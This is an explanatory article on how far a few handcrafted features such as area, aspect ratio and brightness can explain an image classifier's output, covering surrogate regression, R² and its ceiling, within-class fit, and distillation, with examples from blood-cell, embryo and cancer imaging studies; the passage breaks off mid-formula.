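# How much of an image classifier's output a handful of handcrafted features can explain

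## What a classifier outputs and what a handcrafted feature measures

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and assigns the image to one of a fixed set of categories, such as a type of cell or a kind of room. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training on labelled examples sets their millions of adjustable numbers, so nobody writes down the rule they use to sort images. Interpretability research tries to recover part of that rule. One modest approach is to measure a few properties that a person can name and check how well those measurements alone predict the classifier's output.

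In a hypothetical example, a laboratory photographs individual red blood cells in greyscale and trains a network to separate round cells from elongated ones. The network does well on new photographs. For each photograph, the laboratory also computes three numbers: the cell's area, its aspect ratio (length divided by width) and its mean brightness. The laboratory can then ask how much of the network's output these numbers predict, and whether predicting most of it would show how the network works.

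### Score, probability and label

For each image x the network returns a real number f(x), the score, often called the logit. In the cell example, a positive score counts towards "elongated" and a negative one towards "round". The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), turns the score into a probability of "elongated" between 0 and 1. The label is "elongated" when this probability is above 0.5, which is equivalent to a score above 0, and "round" when it is below.

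Converting scores to probabilities compresses the differences between high scores, and converting probabilities to labels removes them. Three cells with scores of 2, 4 and 8 have probabilities of 0.881, 0.982 and 0.9997, and all three have the label "elongated". An explanation of the score has to account for the difference between 4 and 8. An explanation of the probability can almost ignore that difference, but it has to be accurate near the boundary, where a move from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73. An explanation of the label only has to get the side of the boundary right. A simple formula can therefore predict a network's labels well and its scores badly on the same images. A formula can also predict scores well and labels badly. For example, a formula with errors of half a unit tracks scores that run from −8 to 8 very closely, but it will mislabel many cells if many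 of them have scores near zero.

*Feature Gradient Flow for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Garneau and Fletcher, 2022) studies a network that predicts from CT scans whether head and neck cancers will spread. The output can be either a probability, p, or its logarithm. In the cell example, log p almost equals the score when the score is very negative, but flattens out near zero when the score is large. It therefore preserves the differences in score among round cells and shrinks those among elongated ones.

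With more than two categories, the network returns a score f_k for each category k, and the probability of category k is e^(f_k) divided by the sum of e^(f_j) over all categories j. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A single category's score can therefore vary from image to image without affecting the decision, so it is often better to explain the difference between two scores.

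### Measuring shape and brightness

A handcrafted feature is a quantity computed from an image using a fixed formula written by a person. Geometric features describe shape or size, and photometric features describe light or colour. In the cell example, both kinds first need a segmentation, a mask that marks which pixels belong to the cell.

Area is the number N of pixels in the mask multiplied by the area of one pixel, which is how scikit-image, an image-processing library for the Python language, computes it. Aspect ratio takes more work. Averaging the coordinates u of the pixels in the mask gives the centre μ. The covariance matrix

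C = (1/N) Σ (u − μ)(u − μ)ᵀ

then holds the second moments, which record how far the pixels spread around the centre in each direction. Its two eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂, are the variances along the cell's longest and shortest directions. In a filled ellipse the variance along an axis is a quarter of the squared half-length, so the full lengths of the axes are 4√λ₁ and 4√λ₂, and the aspect ratio is √(λ₁/λ₂). A circle has an aspect ratio of 1, and a cell of 12 by 6 micrometres has one of 2. Turning or enlarging the cell changes nothing.

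Papers name these features inconsistently, so the formula is a more reliable guide than the name. The *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (2016), a reference standard for features of medical scans, defines elongation as the inverse ratio, √(λ_minor/λ_major), so a shape that is not elongated at all scores 1 and the 12 by 6 cell would score 0.5. D'Costa, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Differential sensitivity to hypoxia enables shape‐based classification of sickle cell disease*, use "roundness", 4 × area/(π × major axis²). *A Hybrid Framework for Red Blood Cell Labeling* uses the same expression but calls it an area ratio. For a perfect ellipse, this expression equals width divided by length, which is the standard's elongation.

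Brightness is the mean intensity m = (1/N) Σ I(u), where I(u) is the intensity of pixel u and N is the number of pixels inside the mask. Contrast has several definitions. Two simple ones are the standard deviation s of the same intensities and the coefficient of variation, s/m. Doubling the exposure doubles both m and s, so s/m stays the same. Stray light that adds the same amount to every pixel raises m but does not change s, so s/m falls.

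Brightness therefore needs calibration, so that a value of 100 means the same amount of light in every photograph. The *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* warns that intensity statistics are "not meaningful if the intensity scale is arbitrary". Even on a fixed scale, the coefficient of variation can be impossible to interpret as contrast if the scale includes negative values, because the mean can fall close to zero or below it. For one way of processing the initiative's benchmark scan, the mean is −49 and the coefficient of variation is −4.59.

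Jin and colleagues give formulas for overall brightness, tumour extent and the logarithm of the aspect ratio, three features very similar to those in the cell example. They define overall brightness as the sum of the intensities, Σ I(u), rather than the mean, so a large tumour counts as brighter than a small one of the same shade. Their covariance matrix weights every pixel by its intensity, so a bright patch at one end of a tumour changes the tumour's measured shape. Both choices are legitimate, but they matter when interpreting any result because each mixes geometry with intensity, which the features' plain-English names don't show.

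### How the measurements go wrong

Most measurement errors start with the mask. If the laboratory's mask extends one pixel too far on every side of a cell with half-axes of 28 and 14 pixels, the measured area rises by 11 per cent, but the aspect ratio falls only from 2.00 to 1.93. Merged cells cause larger errors. If two round cells of equal size touch and the mask treats them as one object, the formula returns an aspect ratio of √5, about 2.24, which is more elongated than the 12 by 6 cell.

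Features that use the outline are even more fragile. Circularity, 4π × area/perimeter², is a standard measure of cell shape, but D'Costa and colleagues dropped it for their smartphone-microscope images of sickle cells because it led to artefacts in the outlines and wrong shape classes. Roundness, which needs only an area and an axis length, worked better. The perimeter depends entirely on the jagged edge pixels, whereas area and second moments use every pixel inside the outline.

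*RedTell* (Sadafi, Bordukova and colleagues, 2023) describes a working version of the laboratory's procedure. The software segments each red cell and computes 135 features for it: 14 for shape, a count of small compartments inside the cell, and, in each of two microscope channels, 18 for intensity and 42 for texture. The microscope images the two channels one after the other, and a cell can shift in between. The software still applies the mask from the first image to the second, and discards pixels of zero intensity. The paper's justification is that brightness inside a cell is even or symmetric, so part of the cell can stand for the whole. That is reasonable for an evenly bright cell but weaker for one with a pale centre and a dark rim.

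The masks in RedTell come from a trained neural network, so even a handcrafted feature can depend on a learned step. Errors in the masks can add noise to the features, which makes them worse at predicting the classifier's output. That shortfall is easy to mistake for evidence that the classifier uses information the features don't measure.

### Attributes and concept scores

An attribute is a property that people assign by looking. In one study, D'Costa and colleagues compute roundness by formula and also ask an expert to mark cells as sickle-shaped, holly-leaf-shaped, granular, unsickled or none of these. Attributes are useful because they can describe shapes, such as "holly leaf", that no short formula captures. However, another expert may mark the cells differently, and nobody can say exactly which pixels the judgement depends on.

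A concept score is a network's estimate of such a property. *SIC* (2025) describes the best-known use, the concept bottleneck model, in which one network learns to predict concepts that people have defined in advance and a classifier then works from those predictions. Unlike a measured aspect ratio, a network's score for "elongated" may also respond to other things that went along with elongation in the training images. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) audits concept scores for photographs of the retina from two sources, a medical segmentation network and a vision-language model, by fitting a simple model to how each score shifts when parts of the image change. The fit was generally closer for the segmentation network and more variable for the vision-language model. Explaining a classifier with concept scores therefore leaves a second network to explain, while area and aspect ratio depend, at most,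 on a mask that a person can check by eye.

### Predicting the classifier instead of the truth

Write φ(x) for the list of features of image x, here area, aspect ratio and mean brightness, and y for the true label, what the cell really is. A surrogate is a simple model g that predicts the classifier's output from the features alone:

f(x) ≈ g(φ(x)).

Jin and colleagues write the same relation with the letters g and φ swapped, and they do not expect it to hold exactly for a deep network.

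The model g is a surrogate because it learns to predict the classifier's output rather than the original labels. In a short code example from *ReasonX* (2026), a neural network learns from the original labels and then labels the same data, and a decision tree at most three questions deep learns from the network's labels. A tree that learned from the original labels would be a second, simpler classifier with no particular connection to the network.

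LIME, a popular explanation method, also fits a linear model to a classifier's output, but its inputs record which segments of one image are present and which are hidden (*What does LIME really see in images?*, 2021). The fitted model shows where in that image the evidence lies. It has no coefficient for aspect ratio, so it can't be used to compare cells by shape.

Agreement with f and agreement with y can differ even on simple data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs from tables of personal data. A linear surrogate explained 92 per cent of the variance (R²) in the network's output but only 67 per cent of the variance in the actual costs. It predicted costs less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to them, which explained 78 per cent, while the network explained 87 per cent. Some of the gap between the two linear models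 is probably specific to this network, since their fits on the same data would coincide if the network's errors had no linear trend. The example doesn't involve images, but the same distinction applies to image classifiers.

### Three questions about the same features

People who say that a feature "explains" a classifier may mean any of three things.

The claim that handcrafted features explain a classifier may mean that the features φ are enough to predict the label y. *A framework of computer vision-enhanced microfluidic approach for automated assessment* offers evidence of this sort: seven shape measurements separate 1,560 normal and 1,270 sickled red cells into distinct clusters. This separation is a property of the cells and does not depend on any trained network.

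Saying that handcrafted features explain a classifier may mean that the features φ predict its output f over a stated set of images. Measuring features alongside a classifier does not show how well they predict its output. In *A deep convolutional neural network for classification of red blood cells*, a network sorts the cells of sickle-cell patients into types, and a separate step then measures area, axes and elongation for each type. These measurements describe the sorted cells, but a surrogate is needed to find out how much of the network's output they could predict.

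Saying that the features explain the output may also mean that the classifier relies on them, so that changing the aspect ratio while holding everything else in the image fixed would change the score. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that record associations from methods that intervene. Fitting a surrogate to a collection of photographs records associations, so it does not by itself show reliance, which is a claim about interventions.

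The cell example shows how all three differ. Suppose that in the laboratory's photographs round cells have an aspect ratio of about 1.1 and a mean brightness of about 140, while elongated cells have an aspect ratio of about 2.0 and a mean brightness of about 100. Suppose also that the network computes f = (120 − m)/5, where m is the mean brightness. Round cells then score about −4 and elongated cells about 4, and the network labels every cell correctly.

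A surrogate that uses only aspect ratio, a straight line through those two points, predicts these scores very well. If we stretch the image of a round cell until its aspect ratio is 2.0 and keep its brightness at 140, the surrogate's prediction rises to 4, but the network's score stays at −4.

Next, the laboratory photographs a second batch in which uneven staining makes brightness vary at random from cell to cell. Aspect ratio still separates round cells from elongated ones, by definition, but it no longer predicts the network's output. Brightness predicts that output perfectly, although it is unrelated to the cells' true shape.

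| Feature and batch | Predicts the true label y? | Predicts the score f? | Does the network rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect ratio, first batch | yes | yes | no |
| Mean brightness, first batch | yes | yes | yes |
| Aspect ratio, second batch | yes | no | no |
| Mean brightness, second batch | no | yes | yes |

Only the last column is the same in both batches. The other two depend on which photographs the laboratory took, so a figure for how well features predict a classifier's output means little unless the reader knows which images it was measured on.

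### What a partial explanation is good for

Wan and colleagues list the usual reasons for interpretability, including diagnosing failures, building user trust and improving safety in medicine and driving. A handful of features has more specific uses, such as catching artefacts. If mean brightness alone predicts most of the score of a network meant to classify by shape, the laboratory has reason to check its lamp and staining before trusting the network, even though the surrogate does not yet show that the network relies on brightness.

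A second use is predicting errors. Once the laboratory has confirmed that the network depends on brightness in the way described, it can calculate the effect of a new lamp that adds 30 to every pixel. The brightness of elongated cells will rise from 100 to 130, and their scores will fall from 4 to −2. The laboratory can therefore predict, before photographing any cells under the new lamp, that the network will misclassify all the elongated ones as round.

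The third use is scientific. Suppose a network predicts a disease from images better than any measurement specialists already use, and area, shape and brightness predict only part of its score. The remainder may contain a sign of the disease that nobody has identified, but it may equally contain noise or another artefact. Features chosen in advance cannot be used to distinguish these possibilities. Jin and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method, which is that the user has to supply the features, so it may work less well when a network mostly uses unexpected ones.

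## Surrogate regression and the share of variance explained

Surrogate regression fits a second model, the surrogate, to a classifier's scores and reports R², the share of the scores' variance that the surrogate predicts. R² is harder to interpret than to compute, because very different situations can produce the same value.

### Fitting and testing the surrogate

The laboratory starts with photographs that the network wasn't trained on. Training pushes the scores of training images towards their labels, sometimes using details found in only one image, so a relation between features and scores in those images may not hold for new cells. The photographs should also come from the population that the claim is about. A figure for carefully prepared slides from one clinic doesn't apply to smartphone pictures from another.

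Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 such photographs. It runs the network on each one, records the score f, and computes the three features, having settled the masks and formulas before looking at any scores. It then sets 300 photographs aside and fits the surrogate to the other 700. A linear surrogate has the form

g(φ) = a + b₁ · area + b₂ · aspect ratio + b₃ · brightness,

and least squares finds the four numbers that minimise the sum of (f − g)². The true labels play no part. All the cells from one patient should go into the same group, because they share staining and lighting, and a surrogate tested on cells from a familiar slide will look better than it is.

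On the 300 photographs it set aside, the laboratory computes

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the mean score of those photographs. R² is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the surrogate does no better than predicting the mean score for every cell. It is negative if the surrogate does worse than that, which can happen on new images. R² is also stricter than a correlation. If every prediction were two units too high, the correlation between predictions and scores would stay the same but R² would fall.

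*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses the same formula to measure fidelity, but over altered copies of a single input. The score describes how well a surrogate fits near that input, and it can be high even when no single surrogate fits a whole collection of inputs.

A network with several categories returns several scores, each with its own R², and the average R² depends on how they are weighted. Suppose one score has a variance of 10 and an R² of 0.9, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.1. The plain average is 0.5, while the average weighted by variance is 0.83. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026), which applies a network to data from quantum simulators, argues for weighting by variance because only that average is still a share of variance. The paper also separates R² for individual images from R² for groups of images with the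 same label. Likewise, if the laboratory averages the scores of all of a patient's cells, most of the variation from cell to cell disappears, and R² per patient can be much higher than R² per cell even though the surrogate is no better.

### The ceiling for a set of features

If a linear surrogate reaches an R² of 0.4, either the features carry little information about the score or a weighted sum is the wrong way to combine them. To tell which, we need to know the highest R² that any formula could achieve with the same features.

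In terms of squared error, the best possible prediction from φ is the conditional mean E[f|φ], the average score of all images with those feature values. The variance of the score splits into two parts:

Var(f) = Var(E[f|φ]) + E[Var(f|φ)].

The first part is variation between images with different feature values. The second is variation among images whose feature values are identical, which no function of the features can predict. The ceiling for any surrogate on these features is therefore

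R²max = Var(E[f|φ]) / Var(f).

The error of a particular surrogate g splits in a similar way:

E[(f − g)²] = E[Var(f|φ)] + E[(E[f|φ] − g)²].

There is no cross term, because among images with the same feature values the deviations of f from its conditional mean average to zero. Dividing by Var(f) gives

1 − R² = (1 − R²max) + (R²max − R²).

The gap between the surrogate's R² and the ceiling arises because the formula doesn't use all the relevant information in the features. Adding a nonlinear term or an interaction term could close this gap. The remaining variance, between the ceiling and 1, depends on information that the features don't contain.

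Eshbaugh gives an example of a low R² caused entirely by the surrogate's form. The paper calls the R² of the best linear surrogate the linearity score, λ(f). In one experiment, a network with a single input x, between −4 and 4, learned the function x·sin(x) with an R² of 0.98 against noisy data, but its linearity score was −0.01. The function is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line is flat and explains none of the variance. Because x is the network's only input, it determines the output completely, so the ceiling on R² is exactly 1 and the whole gap comes from using a straight line.

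A surrogate can make errors because its features lack information that the network uses. Suppose two cells have the same area, aspect ratio and mean brightness, but only one has a dark rim. If the network scores them 5 and 1, any surrogate that uses only those three features must predict the same score for both. Its best prediction is 3, which is off by 2 for each cell.

Nobody knows the ceiling exactly for a real classifier, but the laboratory can estimate it from below. It can fit a more flexible model, such as an ensemble of decision trees, and test it on the held-out images. If the trees explain 0.6 of the variance and the linear model explained 0.4, then at least 0.2 of the linear model's shortfall was due to its linear form. The cause of the remaining 0.4 is unclear, since the trees might do better with more data. The laboratory can also find pairs of cells with nearly identical features.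 Half the mean squared difference between their scores estimates E[Var(f|φ)]. Small mismatches in the features tend to inflate that difference, so this estimate of the ceiling also tends to be too low.

The ceiling is informative only for a short list of features. With hundreds of features recorded to many decimal places, no two images share the same values. A large enough table could then look up every image's score from its feature values, so the ceiling approaches 1 whatever the features measure.

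### Separating the classes is the easy part

Much of the variation in a good classifier's score comes from the difference between the classes. Suppose round and elongated cells are equally common and have mean scores of −3 and +3, with a variance of 4 within each class. Each class mean is 3 units from the overall mean of zero, so the difference between the classes contributes 9 of the total variance of 13.

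A feature that separates the two classes perfectly, but is unrelated to the score within either class, explains 9/13 of the variance, or 69 per cent. The true label would explain the same share, and so would a smudge that appeared only on slides of elongated cells. A better set of features that also captures a quarter of the variance within each class explains (9 + 1)/13, or 77 per cent. That is only 8 points higher, although these features partly predict how the network scores cells of the same class and the first feature does not.

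Within-class R² makes that difference visible. It replaces the overall mean in the denominator with the mean of each image's own class:

R²within = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄_class)².

By this measure the class-separating feature scores 0 and the better set scores 25 per cent.

The R² across all cells and the R² within a class can even have opposite signs. For example, a feature might have class means of −1 and +1 and a variance of 0.25 within each class, with the within-class variation unrelated to the score. The best line through all the cells has a slope of 2.4 and explains 55 per cent of the variance. Within each class, however, the line's predictions still vary with the feature, and the R² is −45 per cent.

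Overall R² also tends to rise as the classifier improves. If further training moved the mean scores to −6 and +6 and left the within-class variance at 4, the class-separating feature would explain 36/40, or 90 per cent, of the variance. R² would be higher even though nobody had learned anything new about the network. A report of variance explained should therefore give the within-class R² next to the overall one.

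*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes work that computes a surrogate's fidelity separately for each class when the classes are unequal in size. That work forms the classes from either the true labels or the classifier's predictions. For R², the true labels are usually the better choice, because grouping cells by the network's predictions cuts each group off at a score of zero, which changes the variance within it.

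### Confident outputs, chance fit and noisy features

The probability is a poor substitute for the score when the classifier is confident. Suppose four equally common kinds of cell have scores of −8, −4, 4 and 8. A feature that only separates negative scores from positive ones explains 90 per cent of the variance in the scores but 99.97 per cent of the variance in the probabilities, because the logistic function maps both 4 and 8 to just below 1. Using probabilities can also understate how much a feature explains. A feature equal to the score would give a linear R² of 1 for the scores but 0.91 for the probabilities, because a straight line cannot follow the S-shaped curve. Eshbaugh tested the linearity score only on networks that predict a quantity, and notes that using it on classifiers would mean adapting it to their scores or probabilities.

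Features can also fit by luck. With n images there are n − 1 independent directions in which the scores can vary around their mean, and k random features span k of them. On average, they capture a share k/(n − 1) of the variance in the images used for fitting. Fifty random features on 200 images give 50/199, or 25 per cent, while 135 random features, as many as the red-cell software RedTell computes for each cell, would give 68 per cent. Adjusted R² corrects for this:

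adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1),

which brings the 25 per cent back to 0. It does not correct for picking the best 50 features out of 1,000 on the same images. Held-out images do, provided that nobody used them to choose the features. On new images, the 50 random features would typically have an R² of about −0.3, because the surrogate has learned coincidences.

A small p-value is little evidence of a strong association, because in a large sample even a very weak association would be unlikely to arise by chance. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* compares breast density with the risk score that the Mirai network computes from mammograms. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement in ranking, was 0.07, with a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹². Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that density and risk score put 53.5 per cent of pairs of women in the same order, compared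 with 50 per cent expected by chance.

Measurement error works in the opposite direction and lowers R². The reliability of a feature is the share of its measured variance that reflects real differences between cells. If its errors are random, they don't change its covariance with the score, but they do increase its variance. For a single feature,

R² = Cov(f, φ)² / (Var(f) · Var(φ)),

so a reliability of 0.8 multiplies R² by 0.8 and turns a true value of 0.5 into 0.4. The missing 0.1 looks exactly like information that the feature lacks. The laboratory can estimate reliability by photographing and measuring each cell twice and correlating the results, though it will miss any error that repeats, such as a mask that always swallows the same neighbouring cell. With several features, noise also shifts credit between them. If the network responds only to aspect ratio, and the masks measure aspect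 ratio badly, brightness will pick up part of the coefficient whenever the two go together.

The "noise ceiling" common in psychology is a different quantity, because it reflects noise in the target. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* predicts people's ratings of images from the internal features of 180 networks, and compares the accuracy with how well the raters agree with each other, since two people can rate the same picture differently. A trained classifier normally returns the same score each time it processes the same image, so in surrogate regression the noise is almost entirely in the features.

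### Features that overlap

When features are correlated, the share of variance each one explains has no single value, because it depends on the order in which they enter the regression. Suppose aspect ratio alone explains 50 per cent of the score's variance, brightness alone explains 45 per cent, and both together explain 60 per cent. If aspect ratio enters first, brightness adds 10 percentage points and looks unimportant, whereas aspect ratio adds 15 if brightness enters first.

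The order in which the features enter the regression doesn't matter if the laboratory reports their overlap separately. Here aspect ratio uniquely explains 15 points of the variance, brightness uniquely explains 10, and either feature can explain the other 35. *Object Space is Embodied* (2024) uses similar subtractions to separate the variance explained by objects' visual features from the variance explained by features of handling them, and shows the shared part as a separate region in a diagram.

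iDAScore, a commercial network that rates embryos for fertility treatment from time-lapse images, provides a case with real data. *Towards Automation in IVF* gives the mean and spread of its scores for about 3,600 embryos, grouped by the day on which the embryo was fully developed and by embryologists' grades of its two tissues, the inner cell mass and the trophectoderm, or outer layer. Embryos ready on day 5 averaged 8.2, those ready on day 6 averaged 5.6 and those ready on day 7 averaged 3.9. The group sizes, means and spreads imply that day of development accounts for about 45 per cent of the variance in scores, the inner cell mass grade for about 33 per cent and the trophectoderm grade for about 32 per cent. These shares add up to 110 per cent, so they must overlap. Together, the three could explain anywhere from 45 per cent of the variance upwards, and only a regression on all three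 would give the exact figure. Embryologists assign the grades by eye, so the grades are attributes rather than handcrafted features.

### Varying the features independently

One remedy for overlap is to make images in which the features are uncorrelated. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, did this by rendering pictures and varying factors such as an object's position, colour and viewpoint in every combination. For each factor k, they averaged the network's response over all the other factors, which gives a mean response F_k for every setting of that factor. The residual Δ is whatever remains after adding up these means. Because the factors vary independently, the parts are uncorrelated and the variances add up exactly:

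Var(F) = Σ Var(F_k) + Var(Δ).

Each factor then has one share of the variance, whatever the order of entry.

In their simplest experiment, a black rectangle of constant area appeared on a white background in 36 positions and 12 aspect ratios. They recorded the responses of three successive layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

| AlexNet layer | Position | Aspect ratio | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
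| pool5 (earliest) | 49.8% | 9.5% | 40.8% |
| fc6 | 45.1% | 22.3% | 32.6% |
| fc7 (latest) | 33.9% | 37.0% | 29.1% |

Deeper in the network, the responses depend less on the rectangle's position and more on its shape. Position and aspect ratio determine the whole image in this experiment, so some function of these two features could explain all of the variance. The regression leaves a residual because it adds separate effects for position and aspect ratio, and a sum of this kind cannot express how the response to a given aspect ratio changes with position.

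Aubry and Russell found similar trends with rendered chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds. In AlexNet, the share of variance due to the particular model of chair or car shown rose from 28 per cent in pool5 to 49 per cent in fc7, while the share due to viewpoint fell from 26 to 16 per cent. Background colour accounted for 35 per cent of the variance in the last layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, compared with 14 per cent in AlexNet, which was trained to recognise objects. On real photographs of objects from 41 viewpoints, the trends were the same but weaker, and the residual was still 40 per cent in the last layer.

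These shares still depend on the experimenter's choices. The number of aspect ratios sampled makes no difference, as the paper points out, but including very long, thin rectangles would give aspect ratio a larger share. The analysis also covers responses inside the network, not class scores, and a factor's share of the variance in those responses need not match its importance for the output.

### The same surrogate on different images

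With ordinary photographs, the mix of images can change R² as much as the choice of features does. In the cell example, the class-separating feature explained 69 per cent of the variance when the two classes were equally common. If only one cell in ten is elongated, the difference between the class means contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 3.24 to the variance instead of 9, and the same feature explains 3.24/7.24, or 45 per cent, of the variance in the same network's output. For the better set of features, the within-class R² is 25 per cent in both mixes, which is another reason to report it.

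Selecting similar images has a comparable effect. He, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation between artificial intelligence-based IDAScore and embryo morphokinetic parameters*, studied a later version of the embryo network on 102 early embryos with the same manual grade and 210 later ones all graded 4AA. They split the scores into high and low groups and used logistic regression to look for measurements that predicted the group. Among the early embryos, the only measurement left in the final model was the time from two cells to three, and each extra hour multiplied the odds of a high score by 0.41.

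That is evidence of an association with the score among embryos that look alike to embryologists, which resembles a within-class result. But an odds ratio doesn't measure the share of variance explained, and splitting the score into two categories discards most of its detail. It is also puzzling that trophectoderm grade was a significant predictor among the later embryos, because the last letter of 4AA is that grade and the selection should have left no differences in it.

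Fidelity can also be much lower in one region of the data than in another. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house data from the middle 80 per cent of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, but only 0.29 in the bottom tenth. An average over all three groups would have hidden how poorly the linear explanation fits the bottom tenth.

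### Regressions on medical images

Few medical studies seem to regress a network's output on measured features and report the R². The closest match is *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* by Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), who trained a network on tissue slides from 3,652 patients with bowel cancer to produce a risk score for death from the disease. They then regressed that score on other descriptions of each case in two validation sets of 1,239 and 738 cases.

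Their first regression used facts a doctor would already have, including age, sex, tumour grade, how deeply the tumour had grown and whether it had reached the lymph nodes. These explained 18 per cent of the variance in the risk score in both sets. The second used patterns in the tissue. Another network grouped small patches of the slides into 200 clusters by visual similarity, and the researchers measured how much of each cluster a case contained. Together, the 200 amounts explained 73 per cent of the variance in the first set and 80 per cent in the second. Ten of them, chosen step by step, explained 57 and 61 per cent.

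Chance fit does not account for these figures. Two hundred random features would explain 16 per cent of the variance in the first set and 27 per cent in the second, but Wulczyn and colleagues report adjusted R², which corrects for this. The adjustment doesn't correct for choosing ten patterns out of 200, but the same ten did about equally well in two sets of patients from different years, so luck in choosing them probably explains little of the result.

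The individual coefficients were less stable than the total variance explained. One pattern, mostly medium-grade tumour with irregular tubes, had a coefficient of −0.23 in the first set and −0.04 in the second, where it was no longer statistically significant. Such instability would be expected when features overlap. Another of the ten patterns was out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumour. Its coefficient was significant only in the first set, but it shows that an artefact of the microscope can count towards the variance explained.

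The patterns are not handcrafted features, because no formula defines them. Three pathologists described the top ten in words, and people learned to recognise the most important one, small clusters of tumour cells next to fat, with 87 to 95.5 per cent accuracy. Still, a second network measures the amount of each pattern, and some of the 57 to 80 per cent of variance explained may reflect properties that the network's clusters capture but the pathologists' descriptions leave out.

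Newer studies with handcrafted features tend to predict something other than the classifier's output. *Computational Mapping of Reactive Stroma in Prostate Cancer Yields Interpretable, Prognostic Biomarkers* (2026) measured cell nuclei and collagen fibres in prostate tissue and trained several simple models on these measurements to recognise reactive stroma, a change in the tissue around a tumour. The best model had an AUROC (the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one) of 0.728, against 0.85 for the paper's deep network. The paper concludes that the network captures patterns beyond the measured features. That may be right, but the simple models were trained on the true labels, so their results don't show how much of the network's score the nuclei and fibres could predict. Regressing that score on the same measurements would test this directly.

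Other papers relate handcrafted features to a network's internal features rather than its final score. *Rad-VLSM* (2026) compares radiomic features, which are handcrafted features of medical scans, with the internal features of a network that outlines and diagnoses lesions. The highest correlation is about 0.52, so the best-matched radiomic feature accounts for roughly 27 per cent of the variance of one internal feature. Because this is the largest of many correlations, it is probably partly due to chance, and it only weakly supports the paper's statement that the network "implicitly encodes meaningful clinical phenotypes". *Rad4XCNN* (2024) also uses radiomic features to explain what a network computes internally.

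*Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images* reverses the regression, using the internal features of several networks to predict the average intensity, area and circularity of gastruloids (clumps of stem cells that imitate an early embryo). If a network's features predict area, the network retains information about area, but its output may not depend on it.

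### High fidelity without the accuracy

A surrogate with a high R² on the right target can still miss whatever makes the classifier accurate. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, where the linearity score was 0.92, the surrogate missed 8 per cent of the variance in the network's output. A linear model fitted directly to the costs is by definition the best linear predictor of them on the same data, so no linear surrogate can predict them better. The network explained 87 per cent of the variance in costs, compared with 78 per cent for the direct linear model. That entire advantage must lie in the 8 per cent that the surrogate misses.

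The surrogate's figure of 67 per cent for the costs is hard to believe. If all the fits and tests used the same data, the 11-point gap between the two linear models would come from a linear trend left in the network's errors. Those errors are only 13 per cent of the variance in costs, so removing the trend would raise the network's share from 87 to 98 per cent. Training should have made such an easy improvement. A small or unusual test set is a more likely explanation. This doesn't affect the main argument, which depends only on the 78 per cent.

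Another version of the paper adds a network that predicts the strength of concrete. The linear surrogate missed about 36 per cent of the variance in the network's output, a linearity score of about 0.64, and the missing part appeared to contain nearly all of the network's improvement over a linear model. A network trained on Californian house prices showed the same pattern. In the experiment that divided the housing data by income, the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle of the range and 0.086 smaller in the top tenth, although fidelity was about 0.65 in both. The top tenth was outside the network's training range, and the network was so inaccurate there that a rough copy of it did better.

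All of these are tables of numbers rather than images, but the algebra is the same for a classifier's score. The variance a surrogate misses may be noise, or it may be what makes the network better than a simple formula. For this reason, economists who trained a network on mug shots searched for new features in the variance that known features left unexplained. R² weights all variance equally, including differences between scores of 6 and 8 that never change a decision.

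## Distillation and agreement with the classifier's decisions

Researchers interested only in the network's decisions can use distillation, which trains a second model (the student) to reproduce the labels that a trained model (the teacher) assigns to a set of images. A student whose only inputs are the features φ(x) is a surrogate, and researchers can judge it by the share of the network's decisions it matches.

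### Training a student on the network's output

As in surrogate regression, the laboratory fits the student on 700 photographs and tests it on the other 300, but the student now learns to predict the network's labels.

The student can take several forms. A linear student, in this case a logistic regression, computes

q(x) = σ(a + b₁ · area + b₂ · aspect ratio + b₃ · brightness),

where σ is the logistic function and q is the student's probability of "elongated". An additive model replaces each product with a curve, so very dark and very bright cells can both count towards "round". A small decision tree asks a few questions in turn. It might ask whether the aspect ratio exceeds 1.5 and, only if it does, whether the brightness is below 110. The tree can therefore use brightness for long cells alone, which a sum of separate effects cannot do.

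Training minimises the cross-entropy

L = −Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

With hard labels, p is 1 for every image the network classifies as "elongated" and 0 for the rest. With soft labels, p is the network's probability for "elongated". Cells with scores of 0.1 and 8 have the same hard label, but their soft labels are 0.52 and 0.9997, so the student also learns which cells the network classified with low confidence.

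Soft labels lose this advantage when the teacher is very confident, because they are then almost the same as hard labels, as *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out. The usual remedy, from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, is to divide the scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Scores of 4 and 8 give 0.98 and 0.9997 at the ordinary temperature of 1, but 0.73 and 0.88 at a temperature of 4. At very high temperatures the logistic curve is almost straight over the range of scores, so distillation becomes nearly the same as regression on the score.

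The same paper recommends adding a small term that rewards the student for predicting the true labels. That makes sense for building a small, accurate model, but not for explaining a large one. A student trained partly on the true labels will correct some of the network's mistakes, and on those images it no longer describes the network.

### Limiting the number of features

With dozens of features available, the laboratory can add a penalty on the size of the coefficients and minimise

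L + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b_k|),

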